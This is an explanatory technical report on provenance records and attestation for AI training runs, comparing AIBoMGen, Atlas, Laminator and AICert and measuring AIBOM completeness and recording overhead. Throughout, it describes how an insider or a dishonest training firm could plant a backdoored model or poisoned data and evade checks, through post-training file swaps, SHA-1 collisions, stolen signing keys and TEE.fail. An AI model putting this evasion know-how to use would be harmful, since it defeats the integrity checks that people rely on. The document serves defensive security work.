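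Most of this may not apply to the insurer. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but sorting claims letters by urgency is neither. The insurer also can't count on full documentation for the model it downloaded, because providers of openly licensed general-purpose models are exempt from the technical documentation duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Those providers still have to publish a summary of the training content.

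### Writing the record from a hub's public page

Filling in dozens of fields by hand is slow, so some tools fill them in from information already on a model hub. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes two of them. ALOHA copies metadata from a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model, into the matching CycloneDX fields. Its developers tried it on 312 models and reported trouble with missing metadata and cards that follow no standard layout. The OWASP AIBOM Generator takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects its description, licence, configuration and links, then writes a CycloneDX file and scores it for completeness.

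Both tools run after the model has been trained. Suppose the insurer's training ends on Monday with weights whose digest begins 07c3be52, and that night an insider replaces the file with a backdoored version. On Tuesday a colleague uploads the folder to the hub, and on Wednesday someone runs a generator. Any digest it computes will be that of the backdoored file, so every later comparison with the record will succeed. The generator also copies the model card's account of the 40,000 letters, which describes the original model.

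Exposing the swap requires a digest made before Monday night. The team would have one if it had signed the files as soon as training ended, or if a program had written the record during training. A record from Wednesday can still help detect changes made on Thursday, provided it includes digests and the user keeps a copy where the attacker cannot reach it.

Two generators may also produce different records when no tampering has occurred. Radanliev and colleagues cite earlier research in which tools for ordinary software often produced different bills of materials from the same input because they read files and traced dependencies differently. A mismatch between two generated records is therefore weak evidence of tampering, unlike a mismatch between two digests of the same file.

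### What a completeness score measures

In July 2026 Erfan and colleagues reported how complete such records are in practice. From a snapshot of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran the OWASP generator on each and scored the results with the generator's own method. Text-generation models made up 82,591 of the sample, so the results mostly describe language models. The sample excludes private company registries, where the insurer's model would be stored.

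The score runs from 0 to 100 over five categories. In each, the generator divides the number of fields present by the number it looks for, then multiplies by the category's weight:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in category) × weight

The generator assigns 30 points to the model card, 10 to external links, and 20 each to metadata, basic identification and the fields that the format requires. It then reduces the total by 10 per cent if two or three critical fields are missing, or by 20 per cent if four or more are. It deducts a further 5 per cent if five or more important fields are missing.

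The records scored 54.3 on average, with a range of 46.6 to 68.7. Every record earned the full 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and version, which the generator fills in automatically. Model cards scored lowest, with an average of 19.5 per cent of the expected content, worth about 6 of the 30 points. The five category averages add up to roughly 57, so penalties removed nearly 3 points on average.

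| Field | Share of the 97,940 records |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a version-controlled repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use; information about training | 0% |

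The zeros at the bottom probably reflect the generator's limits more than publishers' omissions. It is hard to believe that not one of almost 98,000 model cards mentions an intended use. The tool more likely misses the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The row on descriptions, by contrast, overstates what publishers provide. Nearly every record has a description, so the generator awards the point, but only 211 contain anything beyond filler.

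Publishers who document one aspect of a model tend to document others. Of the models with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49 per cent also stated technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those with neither. This association may simply reflect which organisations have the staff to write documentation.

The formula counts filled fields whether or not the entries are true, so a publisher who invents a dataset scores as high as one who names the real dataset. An honest publisher who leaves a field blank scores lower than both. The fields in the study's results also include no digest of the weights or the data, so a record could score well without giving a recipient any way to detect a changed file.

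Many of the 269 records that reached the top score of 68.7 belong to redistributed or compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A copy can inherit a good model card from the original, regardless of what its new publisher did to the weights.

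## Recording the training run as it happens

A program can write the bill of materials during training instead of compiling it later from a public page. It can then take digests of the files as the training run uses them, which leaves an insider less time to swap the files first.

Tracing weights back to their training data after the run is hard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, an auditor cannot be sure that a set of weights came from a given set of inputs, because weights are generally not reproducible. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, rounding as it goes, and the order can vary between runs. Two untampered runs on the same letters can therefore produce weights that differ in the last decimal places, which makes their digests completely different.

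Somebody or something has to watch the run and write the record. A verifier has to trust this observer, so the choice of observer is the main design decision. If the insurer hires an outside firm to fine-tune its model, the firm would be a poor observer, because it could train on half the letters and record that it used all of them. AIBoMGen gives the job to the operator of a training platform. Atlas and Laminator rely on protected hardware, while AICert relies on a cloud provider's machine with fixed software.

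In principle, the insurer could do without an observer if the firm used a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically, without revealing the data, that it had done the agreed calculation. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment on logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, with 262,144 records of 1,024 attributes each. One pass through the data took 72 seconds, including the proof. They conclude that such proofs are not yet efficient for neural networks.

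### A platform that runs the job itself

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe an open-source training platform from Ghent University and the research centre imec. They want a neutral third party to run it and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back that operator. The platform does not yet handle text, so suppose the insurer brings it the simpler job of training a small model on a table of past claims to predict which new claims need an inspector.

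An engineer at the insurer logs in to a web interface and submits the untrained model, the table and the settings, such as the number of epochs (complete passes through the data). The interface does not let the engineer type commands on the training machine. A scheduler then passes the job to a worker, which downloads the inputs from the platform's storage.

The worker trains the model inside a container. The container has no administrator rights and its own files are read-only, so a faulty or malicious program inside it cannot easily change the surrounding software. During training, the worker records the settings, the exact container image and the job's resource use. A separate scanner regularly checks the container images for known security flaws, and the bill of materials includes a summary of the results.

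When training ends, the worker computes a SHA-256 digest of every artifact and writes an in-toto link, which is in-toto's record of a single step. Shortened, and with invented digests, the link for this job might look like this:

```
{
  "_type": "link",
  "name": "train",
  "materials": {
    "claims.csv":    { "sha256": "3f7a90c2..." },
    "model.keras":   { "sha256": "b8124de6..." },
    "settings.json": { "sha256": "52c9ef07..." }
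  },
  "products": {
    "trained.keras": { "sha256": "d16b35a8..." },
    "metrics.json":  { "sha256": "90e7c41f..." },
    "training.log":  { "sha256": "2ad86b93..." }
  }
}
```

The materials are the step's inputs, and the products are its outputs. The worker signs the link, then writes and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials that refers to it. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to, then reports the job as complete. The engineer downloads the results through URLs that soon expire.

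According to the paper, the worker hashes the inputs after training rather than when they arrive. If something altered the worker's copy of the table in between, the link would contain the digest of the altered table. The change would be found only when someone compared the link with the original table, which the engineer and the platform's storage both still hold. Hashing the inputs on arrival as well would reveal the change at once.

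### Why users cannot bring their own code

Most training jobs run a script that the developer wrote. AIBoMGen does not accept these scripts because they would run on the same machine as the software that writes the record. A dishonest trainer's script could train the model on half the table, leave the full table in place for hashing, and produce a link with correct digests. It could also attack the recording software. Vandendriessche and colleagues considered adding a recorder to the notebooks and pipelines that developers already use, but decided that some steps could still go unobserved.

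An attacker can also use a model file to run malicious code. Keras, the library developers usually use to define TensorFlow models, allows a "Lambda layer", a piece of program code that can run when somebody opens the file. The platform loads models in a safe mode to prevent this. The researchers recommend checking whether current versions of TensorFlow still let such code run. As a further precaution, they suggest Safetensors, a file format that cannot carry code.

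The platform offers only workflows that its operator has approved, which so far means TensorFlow models that sort tables or images into categories or predict a number from them. The insurer needs to fine-tune a language model on letters, which it cannot do there until the operator vets and adds a workflow for it. *AIBoMGen* presents the platform as a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

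The platform signs the records of every job with a single key pair that it manages. Recipients therefore need only one public key, but anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in dedicated hardware and replacing it regularly. They also suggest that each organisation could later hold its own signing key. A training firm with its own key could sign a record for a job that the platform never ran, so the platform would still have to add its own signature.

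Users of AIBoMGen have to trust its operator not to lie. Staff with access to the signing key can sign anything, and an intruder who escapes from a container or finds a flaw in the interface might be able to do the same. The platform has no alarm for suspicious activity. Unlike a neutral operator, a commercial one might gain from lying, because its income comes from the firms whose work it is supposed to observe.

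*AIBoMGen* also proposes listing digests of the platform's own code in each record. This could expose an intruder's changes, but a dishonest operator could still list the digests of the clean version. The paper's plan to run the worker inside a TEE, not yet implemented, is more promising because the chip would provide evidence about the worker's software, and users might be able to bring their own scripts.

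### A recorder beside the pipeline

Intel Labs designed Atlas for customers who do not trust the company that runs the training machines. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) assumes that this company, the hub and even the model's maker may be malicious and may work together. It also assumes that the people who run the log, check the records and use the model can be trusted.

The training company installs a program called an attestation client. In the prototype, most of it runs as a sidecar, a second container beside the one that runs the job. The sidecar follows the job through Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine learning pipelines. The developer keeps their own code, so the letters can go through Atlas unchanged.

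When the letters and the base model arrive, the client hashes each one and checks with a verification service before accepting it. The service first checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the hash matches a reference copy, which Atlas calls a golden value. It then examines the evidence about the machines that produced the input. Finally, it traces the input's history as far back as the insurer's policy requires.

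The client also checks the machine it runs on. Atlas runs the pipeline in Intel TDX, a TEE that isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others). *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains how TDX produces its evidence. Intel's software measures the virtual machine's contents when the virtual machine starts. On request, the processor puts this measurement into a report, along with any data the virtual machine adds, and protects the report with a code that the host cannot forge. A separate protected program checks the code and turns the report into a signed "quote" that outsiders can verify.

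During fine-tuning, the client records settings and changes to the weights. The sidecar records which dataset produced which checkpoint, and which checkpoint became the final model. When fine-tuning ends, the client combines these details with the digests of all inputs and outputs, and signs the result with a key generated inside the TEE. Atlas calls this a transformation attestation.

Atlas writes its records as C2PA manifests. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) created the format to show where photographs and videos came from and who edited them, and it first became popular in photography and journalism. A manifest lists a file's "ingredients", which are the files used to make it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies this to datasets and models. An uncompressed dataset can have its compressed version as an ingredient, and a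 model loaded from several files has several ingredients. Support for producing these manifests automatically was poor, so Intel's researchers had to write their own library of about 2,300 lines.

Vandendriessche and colleagues object that Atlas uses no standard AIBOM format. This seems fair, because although C2PA is an open standard, a tool that expects CycloneDX or SPDX cannot read it as a bill of materials. They also object that Atlas is hard to fit into existing pipelines, which is less convincing because the prototype works through Kubeflow's ordinary interfaces.

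The prototype also falls short of the design because Intel's researchers, to save work, built the verifier into the sidecar. The component that writes the records therefore also checks them. An insurer would need a verifier that the training company does not run. The security analysis in *Atlas* relies on reasoning about the design and includes no staged attacks.

Intel Labs has since released *atlas-cli*, a command-line tool based on this work, but warns that the code in version 0.3.0 is unstable and unsuitable for production. Support for TDX evidence is a separate installation option, which Intel Labs limits to Ubuntu systems on certain Google Cloud machines. An engineer can also use the tool to link a dataset to a model, but doing so after training, without hardware evidence, produces a signed declaration rather than an observation of the run.

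### Chaining one record to the next

A model usually goes through several steps, and a separate attestation for each leaves a dishonest firm free to mix them up. It could present a clean record of data preparation beside a training run that used other data. Suppose the insurer's team removes duplicate letters in one step and fine-tunes the model in the next. Atlas would produce two attestations of roughly this form, where H is the hash function:

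A1 = signed (digest of raw letters, digest of cleaned letters)

A2 = signed (digest of cleaned letters, digest of base model, digest of new weights, H(A1))

The last item in A2 links the two steps. If somebody later rewrites A1 to hide a batch of letters, its digest will no longer match the value in A2. The forger would have to replace A2 as well, then every attestation that refers to it. Spoczynski and colleagues call the result a provenance chain.

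A verifier can also use the chain to detect a missing step. If a clerk corrects a few labels in the cleaned letters using a spreadsheet before training, the dataset that enters the second step matches no output of the first. The verifier can tell from the records that the data changed between the steps, but not whether the clerk corrected the labels or falsified them.

Atlas stores the attestations in a transparency log, an extension of the one that Sigstore uses, which rejects any entry without valid signatures and measurements. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. With four entries, the operator hashes each one to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. The operator then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

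H12 = H(H1, H2)

H34 = H(H3, H4)

root = H(H12, H34)

Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of the root can detect the change. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies only H4 and H12. The verifier hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, combines that with H12, and compares the result with the root. A proof for a tree with a million entries needs only about 20 digests. Atlas can also keep a separate tree for each pipeline and include the root of an earlier tree in a later one, so a verifier does not have to search one large log.

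Each AIBoMGen record covers a single training job and is not yet chained to the others. Vandendriessche and colleagues list automatic links between records as future work.

Laminator links its attestations more loosely, by matching digests. One attestation might record that training produced weights whose digest begins 07c3be52, and another that the model with the same digest scored 81 per cent on a particular set of test letters. A customer can combine the two to learn how well the weights from that training run performed. This lets several organisations contribute attestations without coordinating, but signing one attestation doesn't commit the signer to a particular version of the others.

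### Hashing the data as the program reads it

Laminator comes from the University of Waterloo and Aalto University. It runs the training code inside Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that isolates part of a single program in an "enclave". A Python script called the measurer does the training and computes the digests. The chip's signed quote includes a digest of the enclave's initial contents, including the measurer and its libraries. A recipient can therefore tell which script ran, even if the computer's owner is dishonest.

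For the training step, the enclave takes in the dataset, a description of the model's architecture and the training settings. A small addition to Python's file-opening function copies each file into protected memory and hashes it in the same operation. Training then uses that copy, so the training firm can't have the enclave hash one dataset and train on another. AIBoMGen can prevent this substitution only by keeping outside code off its workers.

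Developers can write measurers in ordinary Python and use PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. But somebody has to certify each new measurer, because a firm could otherwise write one that produced whatever results the firm wanted. The recipient's software holds a list of known enclaves and the types of claim it can accept from each, so a claim about training data is invalid if it comes from an enclave certified only to report accuracy. Duddu and colleagues wrote this list directly into their prototype's code. A real service would need a trusted body to read and approve measurers.

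An approved script can still be wrong. If its privacy method is faulty, the attestation confirms that the method ran but cannot show that it worked. Laminator adds certificates from outside organisations for facts that no calculation can verify, such as where a dataset came from. Recipients therefore need to trust those organisations as well as the chip's manufacturer.

The results are fragments of a model card with digests and signatures attached. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the format proprietary, which seems inconsistent with the Laminator paper. The fields follow the metadata structure that Hugging Face already uses for model cards, though checking the signatures does require Laminator's software or similar software.

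Laminator's main limit is scale. The prototype trains only on the CPU, and it took about two and a half days to train a text classifier with two million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Large datasets also don't fit into protected memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues, from the same research group, give the example of the Pile, a text collection of more than 800 gigabytes. Training programs leave such a dataset on an ordinary disk and fetch records in random order. Whoever controls the disk can change records during training, so a digest taken at the start doesn't guarantee that the program later reads the same data.

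Their newer system hashes each record as the program fetches it. An ordinary running hash would not work, because a different random order would give a different result. They use a multiset hash, in which order does not matter:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b), calculated modulo a large prime

Here M is the collection of records that the program read, h(b) is a number computed from record b, and M_b is how many times the program read it. In a small example with the prime 101, three letters have the values 17, 42 and 88. Their product leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 101, whatever order the program reads them in. If somebody changes the second letter and its value becomes 43, the remainder is 92. After two passes through the unaltered data, each value appears in the product twice and the remainder is 10² = 100, so a verifier has to know how often the program read each letter.

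A dishonest host could still supply the right letters in an order it chose, which can affect the trained model. To prevent this, the program hashes each letter together with its position in the dataset. If it requests letter 2 and receives letter 3, the resulting hash is wrong. Published reference digests are usually ordinary hashes, so the system can also attest that an ordinary digest and a multiset hash came from the same dataset.

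This system covers the GPU too. It combines TDX with NVIDIA's H100, a GPU that has its own TEE and signs a statement about its firmware and configuration. The virtual machine checks that statement and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU before any work begins. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on it, with roughly four to eight billion parameters each. Each record covers the base model, tokenizer, settings, data and resulting weights, so this design would suit the insurer's job better than any of the others. They also used a program called Tamarin to search a formal model of the protocol for attacks and found that its guarantees held. That result applies to the protocol's design, under their assumptions about attackers, and does not rule out bugs in the code.

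### A cloud machine with fixed software

AICert, from the company Mithril Security, starts from the machine's boot process. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements of the software as it loads. A program cannot simply write a value into one of the TPM's registers. It can only add a measurement, which the TPM combines with what is already there:

new value = H(old value, new measurement)

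Software that loads later therefore can't erase the record of what loaded before it. The TPM can sign the registers' contents, and a recipient can then compare them with the values expected for the approved software.

Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* lists the steps in an AICert run. A developer writes a configuration file that names the base model, dataset and settings for Axolotl, an open-source program for fine-tuning language models. AICert starts a cloud machine from a fixed, publicly available system image, and the TPM measures each layer of software as it loads. AICert then hashes the inputs into register 14, runs Axolotl, and hashes the outputs into register 8. Finally, it requests a signed statement of all the registers and returns it with the model.

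The container that runs Axolotl has no network access, according to a published copy of Mithril Security's instructions, so the program can use only what AICert collected and hashed beforehand. With network access, a training firm could truthfully record the 40,000 letters as inputs, then download a few hundred poisoned ones during the run that the record would not show.

A recipient has to do part of the checking by hand. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says the software can recognise its own system image but has no reference values for a customer's inputs and outputs. The paper tells users to compare some of these by SHA-256 digest and others by SHA-1. SHA-1 is unsafe here because researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 digest. A dishonest developer could prepare a clean file and a poisoned file with the same digest, then show the auditor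 the clean one.

The same page calls the certificate "irrefutable proof of model provenance", which is too strong because, by the company's own account, users still have to trust several parties. The TPM is virtual, so the cloud provider both supplies it and administers the machine, and could falsify the certificate. The makers of the system image and the verification software could do the same by hiding a backdoor in them. Mithril responds that anyone can inspect its code and that the scheme removes the need for blind trust in the developer. The insurer may be better off trusting these parties than the developer, since a large cloud provider has little to gain from falsifying one customer's claims model.

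Mithril Security also says in its announcement of *AICert v1.0* that providers can now prove a model was not trained on copyrighted or biased data. The certificate cannot prove this for a fine-tuned model, because it identifies the base model by its digest, which does not show what data the base model was trained on.

### What a verifier has to trust

| | AIBoMGen | Atlas | Laminator | AICert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
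| Root of trust | The platform's operator and signing key | Intel's hardware; the operators of the log and verification service | The chip's manufacturer; bodies that certify datasets and scripts | The cloud provider; Mithril's software |
| Developer's freedom | Own data, model and settings, but no code | Own pipeline and code | Own Python code, once certified | Own data, base model and Axolotl settings |
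| Special hardware | None | Processor with TDX | Processor with SGX, in the prototype | Cloud machine with a TPM |
| Output | CycloneDX AIBOM and in-toto link | C2PA manifests in a log | Signed model card entries | A proof file in its own format |
| GPU | Usable, on the operator's word | Protects data transfers; no evidence from the GPU itself | Not used | Documentation describes no check of the GPU itself |

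The bottom row matters most for large models, because the GPU does nearly all the arithmetic. If the evidence covers only the CPU, a training company that controls the GPU's firmware could make the GPU return false results to an otherwise intact virtual machine. The attestation would then list the right letters and script beside weights that the script did not produce. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect GPUs with TEEs to fill it. They also leave to future work the problem of coordinating several TEEs, which any training run spread over many machines would require.

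Vandendriessche and colleagues object more broadly that designs relying on protected hardware assume near-perfect protection, even though SGX and TDX have both had side-channel flaws. These flaws let an attacker infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory access. Duddu and colleagues reply that most such leaks do not matter here. If an attacker learns what the letters contain, the insurer has a privacy problem, but the training record is still true. The exception is a leak of the key that signs attestations, because anyone who has it can sign false ones. Duddu and colleagues leave protecting that key to the chip makers.

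In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that obtains such keys. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, records the traffic and works out keys from Intel TDX and its AMD equivalent. The attacker can use some of those keys to defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs as well, and so run a job that appears protected without a TEE. The newer system from Waterloo and Aalto, which uses evidence from the GPU, depends on the same kinds of key.

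The manufacturers do not intend to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Atlas and the Waterloo system also treat physical attacks as out of scope.

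The exclusion makes sense when the attacker is a distant intruder or a cloud customer. It is much harder to justify when an outside firm trains the model on its own servers, because the record is meant to check that firm, and the firm can open the machines. The insurer could require the firm to train in the data centre of a cloud provider with no interest in the outcome. The insurer would also have to confirm that the signed quote came from one of that provider's machines, since a key extracted from any genuine processor can sign a convincing quote for a job that ran somewhere else.

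## Measuring what the record costs during training

Every recorder described so far takes some time or hardware away from training. A company can leave a recorder on for every run if it takes a fraction of a per cent, but if it doubles the length of a run, staff will turn it off when a deadline is close, leaving no record of that run. Published figures range from about a tenth of one per cent to more than forty times the normal training time. The researchers recorded very different things, and not all of them compared their results with a run that had no recorder.

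### Five costs and a formula

Recording can slow a training run in five ways. Before training, a program hashes the inputs. During the run it captures events, such as the start of an epoch or a new learning rate, and it hashes checkpoints. Afterwards it writes and signs the record. If the run happens inside a TEE, the isolation also slows the training itself, because the hardware encrypts data moving between chips.

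Relative to the same job without a record, the overhead is:

overhead = (I + N × e + K × c + S) ÷ T + p

T is the training time without a record, I is the time spent hashing inputs, N is the number of events, e is the time to capture one event, K is the number of checkpoints, c is the time to hash one checkpoint, and S is the time to write and sign the record. The last term, p, is the slowdown from isolation as a share of T. The terms in brackets count only time when training waits. Hashing on an idle processor adds nothing to them, but it can still slow training by competing for memory, and only a comparison of whole runs will show that slowdown.

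Suppose the insurer's fine-tuning takes five hours, or 18,000 seconds. Hashing the letters and the base model takes 20 seconds, capturing 10,000 events at a millisecond each takes 10, hashing five checkpoints takes 150, and signing takes 1. The total is 181 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the training time. If the team also uses a TEE that slows training by 12 per cent, the overhead rises to 13 per cent, nearly all of it from the TEE.

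Signing stays cheap for a model of any size, since only hashing has to read every byte.

### Hashing at one gigabyte a second

Assume for illustration that one machine hashes 1 GB per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. Hashing them once after a 30-day run takes 140 seconds, about 0.005% of the run's length.

Checkpoints add much more time. A checkpoint of the same model can approach a terabyte, because it also holds the running averages that the training program needs to resume. If training pauses after every hour while one machine hashes a checkpoint, each pause lasts 1,000 seconds, which would add more than eight days to the 30 days of training.

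| What the program hashes | Training waits | Share of training time |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GB of weights, once after 30 days | 140 seconds in total | 0.005% |
| A 1 TB checkpoint every hour, on one host | 1,000 seconds each hour | 28% |
| The same checkpoint, split over 100 hosts | 10 seconds each hour | 0.28% |

In the last case, each host hashes the 10 GB it already holds, and a signed manifest lists the 100 digests. Training waits for the slowest host, so one machine with a busy disk can delay the whole run. Faster hashing reduces the time in every row proportionally, and some systems, such as Sentry, hash on the GPU.

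The 28 per cent is a share of training time. As a share of wall-clock time, which includes the waiting, it is 22 per cent. Both figures are correct, so a percentage is hard to use unless readers know which time it is a share of.

Digests take up far less storage than the checkpoints they identify. A 30-day run with hourly checkpoints produces 720 of them, which fill 720 terabytes at one terabyte each, while their SHA-256 digests fill about 23 kilobytes. A storage budget for provenance should include retained checkpoints, because a digest is no use to an investigator if the team has deleted the checkpoint. Keeping one checkpoint a day would still take 30 terabytes.

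### Hashing in the background

Training doesn't have to wait for the hash. The training program can copy the checkpoint from the GPUs into ordinary memory and continue while a second program hashes the copy and writes it to disk. At one gigabyte per second, this takes 1,000 seconds, so it finishes long before the next hourly checkpoint. If the team saves a checkpoint every ten minutes instead, the second program falls another 400 seconds behind each time, and copies accumulate until the machine runs out of memory or training has to wait.

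The copy needs a terabyte of memory, or 10 GB on each of 100 hosts, and the hashing uses processor time that the program feeding data to the GPUs may need. Copying is also slower inside a TEE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports about 10 GB a second for encrypted copies between one GPU and its host. At that rate, eight GPUs that each hold an eighth of the terabyte would need 12 or 13 seconds to copy it to host memory.

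Background hashing also gives an insider a little time to alter the copy before the second program reads it. The team can shorten this window by hashing the data in the same pass that writes it to disk. It should also refuse to resume from a checkpoint whose digest is missing or doesn't match, since a crash may stop the run before the hashing finishes. Checking a terabyte at restart adds about 10 seconds across 100 hosts, which is short compared with the other delays a crash causes.

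### What AIBoMGen and Atlas measured

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on one machine with a laptop-class processor, 32 GB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 consumer graphics card. They ran jobs of 5 to 100 epochs and timed training and record generation separately. The last column here is their generation time divided by training time.

| Epochs | Training (seconds) | Generating the record (seconds) | Share |
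|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 | 0.39 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 23.9 | 0.35 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 58.5 | 0.39 | 0.67% |
| 50 | 114.7 | 0.38 | 0.33% |
| 100 | 230.8 | 0.38 | 0.17% |

The share falls because the same 0.4 seconds is spread over a longer run. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the overhead negligible, and for these jobs it was. But they varied only the number of epochs, which doesn't change how many bytes there are to hash. They don't say whether the timed step includes hashing. If it does, and hashing runs at a gigabyte a second, the files can't have been much larger than 400 MB. At that speed, hashing 140 GB of weights would take more than two minutes. If the timed step doesn't include hashing, the figure leaves out the part of the overhead that grows fastest.

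They ran jobs with larger datasets and models but reported only file sizes for them. The bill of materials grew slightly with the dataset and stayed small compared with the dataset and the model. They could have used the same jobs to measure how generation time changes with size.

The evaluation also did not compare AIBoMGen with the same training outside the platform. Any slowdown from its restricted container or its tracking of resource use is therefore included in the table's training column and cannot be separated out. *TRACEs* (2026), which describes provenance records for scientific workflows, acknowledges the same gap. The recorder was on in every timed run, so the results compare ways of storing the record but not runs with and without recording.

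A simple comparison of whole runs wouldn't have reliably shown how much time the record added, because training times at 100 epochs had a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds, about fifteen times as long as generating the record took. Timing the generation step directly was a sensible way to measure such a small addition, although it misses any overhead outside that step.

For Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues report a training overhead of under 8 per cent in all their tests, mainly from generating manifests. They fine-tuned BERT (an older, fairly small language model) and a model that ranks search results. They describe the analysis as preliminary and don't give the number of repeats or a table of run times, so the overhead could be 1 per cent or 7.9. At 8 per cent, a 30-day run would take about 2.4 days longer.

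The Atlas paper also doesn't state whether the baseline ran inside Intel TDX. Earlier work by Chrapek and colleagues, which it cites, found an overhead of less than 10 per cent for language models in Intel's processor TEEs. If the baseline ran on an ordinary machine, isolation should account for a good part of Atlas's overhead, and it would be odd for manifests to account for most of it. Perhaps both sets of runs used TDX. Atlas's figure would then leave out isolation, and the insurer would have to add Chrapek's percentage to it.

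Some of Atlas's overhead is adjustable. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that continuous hardware attestation of every component adds significant overhead, but they don't quantify it. They suggest full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, as expected for work that involves hashing, and caching earlier results cut it by up to half.

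### What event capture costs

Several libraries record events during training for purposes other than detecting tampering, such as reproducing an experiment or comparing settings. Their measurements still help estimate N × e in the formula.

*Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) has the clearest baseline. The experiment trained a model to recognise geological structures, first without provenance capture and then with ProvLake, a system that recorded the start and end of every batch of training examples. Capture added 8.6 seconds to a 21.3-minute run, or 0.67 per cent. *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and Engineering* (2019), an earlier account of this work, reports about 15,000 events per run, so capturing each event added roughly 0.6 milliseconds.

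ProvLake kept overhead low by queuing events and sending many at once, which was faster than writing them to the local disk. According to the earlier account, a very long queue delays the moment when an event reaches the database. That delay makes tampering harder to detect, because until then the event exists only on the machine where an insider may be working.

Pina, Kunstmann and colleagues (2025), in *DLProv*, found a maximum overhead of 1.4 per cent across several deep learning jobs, including the transcription of handwriting. *ProvLight* (2023) tested capture on cloud servers, with 100 recorded attributes for each task. The ProvLight system added 0.24 per cent to half-second tasks and 0.11 per cent to five-second tasks, while ProvLake's overhead fell from 1.71 to 0.26 per cent. The percentage was smaller for longer tasks, as it was for longer runs with AIBoMGen, so a figure for event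 capture should be reported with the task length. On 8 to 64 small devices at the edge of a network, ProvLight's overhead stayed at about 1.5 per cent.

Flowcept is an open-source tool that records events from other programs in one database. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) reports a test of it on up to 1,680 processor cores of the Summit supercomputer. The overhead was usually near zero and reached 1.7 per cent in the hardest case, 100,000 one-second tasks on the largest number of cores. However, the tasks only slept, which left the processor free for the recorder, whereas real training would compete with it. The researchers repeated each test until the 95 per cent confidence interval was within 10 per cent of the median. That margin is wide for measuring an overhead of one or two per cent, although the actual intervals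 may have been narrower.

That test covered Flowcept's link to Dask, which distributes Python tasks over many machines. Flowcept can also collect events from MLflow, a widely used tool for logging training runs, by reading MLflow's database. Reading it from outside should disturb training very little, but the paper gives no timings for this, and such timings would not show the overhead of MLflow's own logging.

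Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, describe the benefits of collecting records "with minimal overhead" using their library, yProv4ML. They report storage sizes but no timings. One record took up 39.82 MB as JSON, a text format, and 8.65 MB after compression. Moving the measurements into Zarr or NetCDF, two formats designed for numbers, reduced it to 2.74 MB and 2.35 MB respectively. A team that wants to use either format should convert the record before signing it.

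These figures, between 0.1 and 2 per cent, all come from recording a modest number of facts about each task. Recording every operation produces far more data. *Flare* (2025), which is about diagnosing faults in large training runs, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. PyTorch's built-in profiler, which logs individual operations, wrote a 5.5 GB file for each training step. Ten thousand steps would fill 55 TB, or about 4.5 TB after compression. Flare therefore traces only selected operations.

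Detailed logging also slows training. *Profiling & Monitoring Deep Learning Training Tasks*, a set of slides by Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, reports that the average epoch of a small job took between 9.61 and 13.65 seconds depending on the tool. Monitoring tools, which sample readings such as GPU use, made almost no difference, while profilers slowed the job noticeably. The slides suggest that profiling a single iteration may be enough. That can reveal a slow operation, but it won't catch an insider who tampers with a different iteration.

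Some systems go further and record which rows of the data contributed to which weight. *ProvQML* (2026) does this for simple models trained inside a database. Training a logistic regression model on a set of emails, each described by 57 numbers, took ProvQML 272.80 seconds, compared with 54 for Radlog, which keeps no such record. Other differences between the two systems could account for some of that fivefold gap. The insurer doesn't need this much detail to find out whether somebody changed a letter. It could check the letters against a list of their digests, which would take far less computation.

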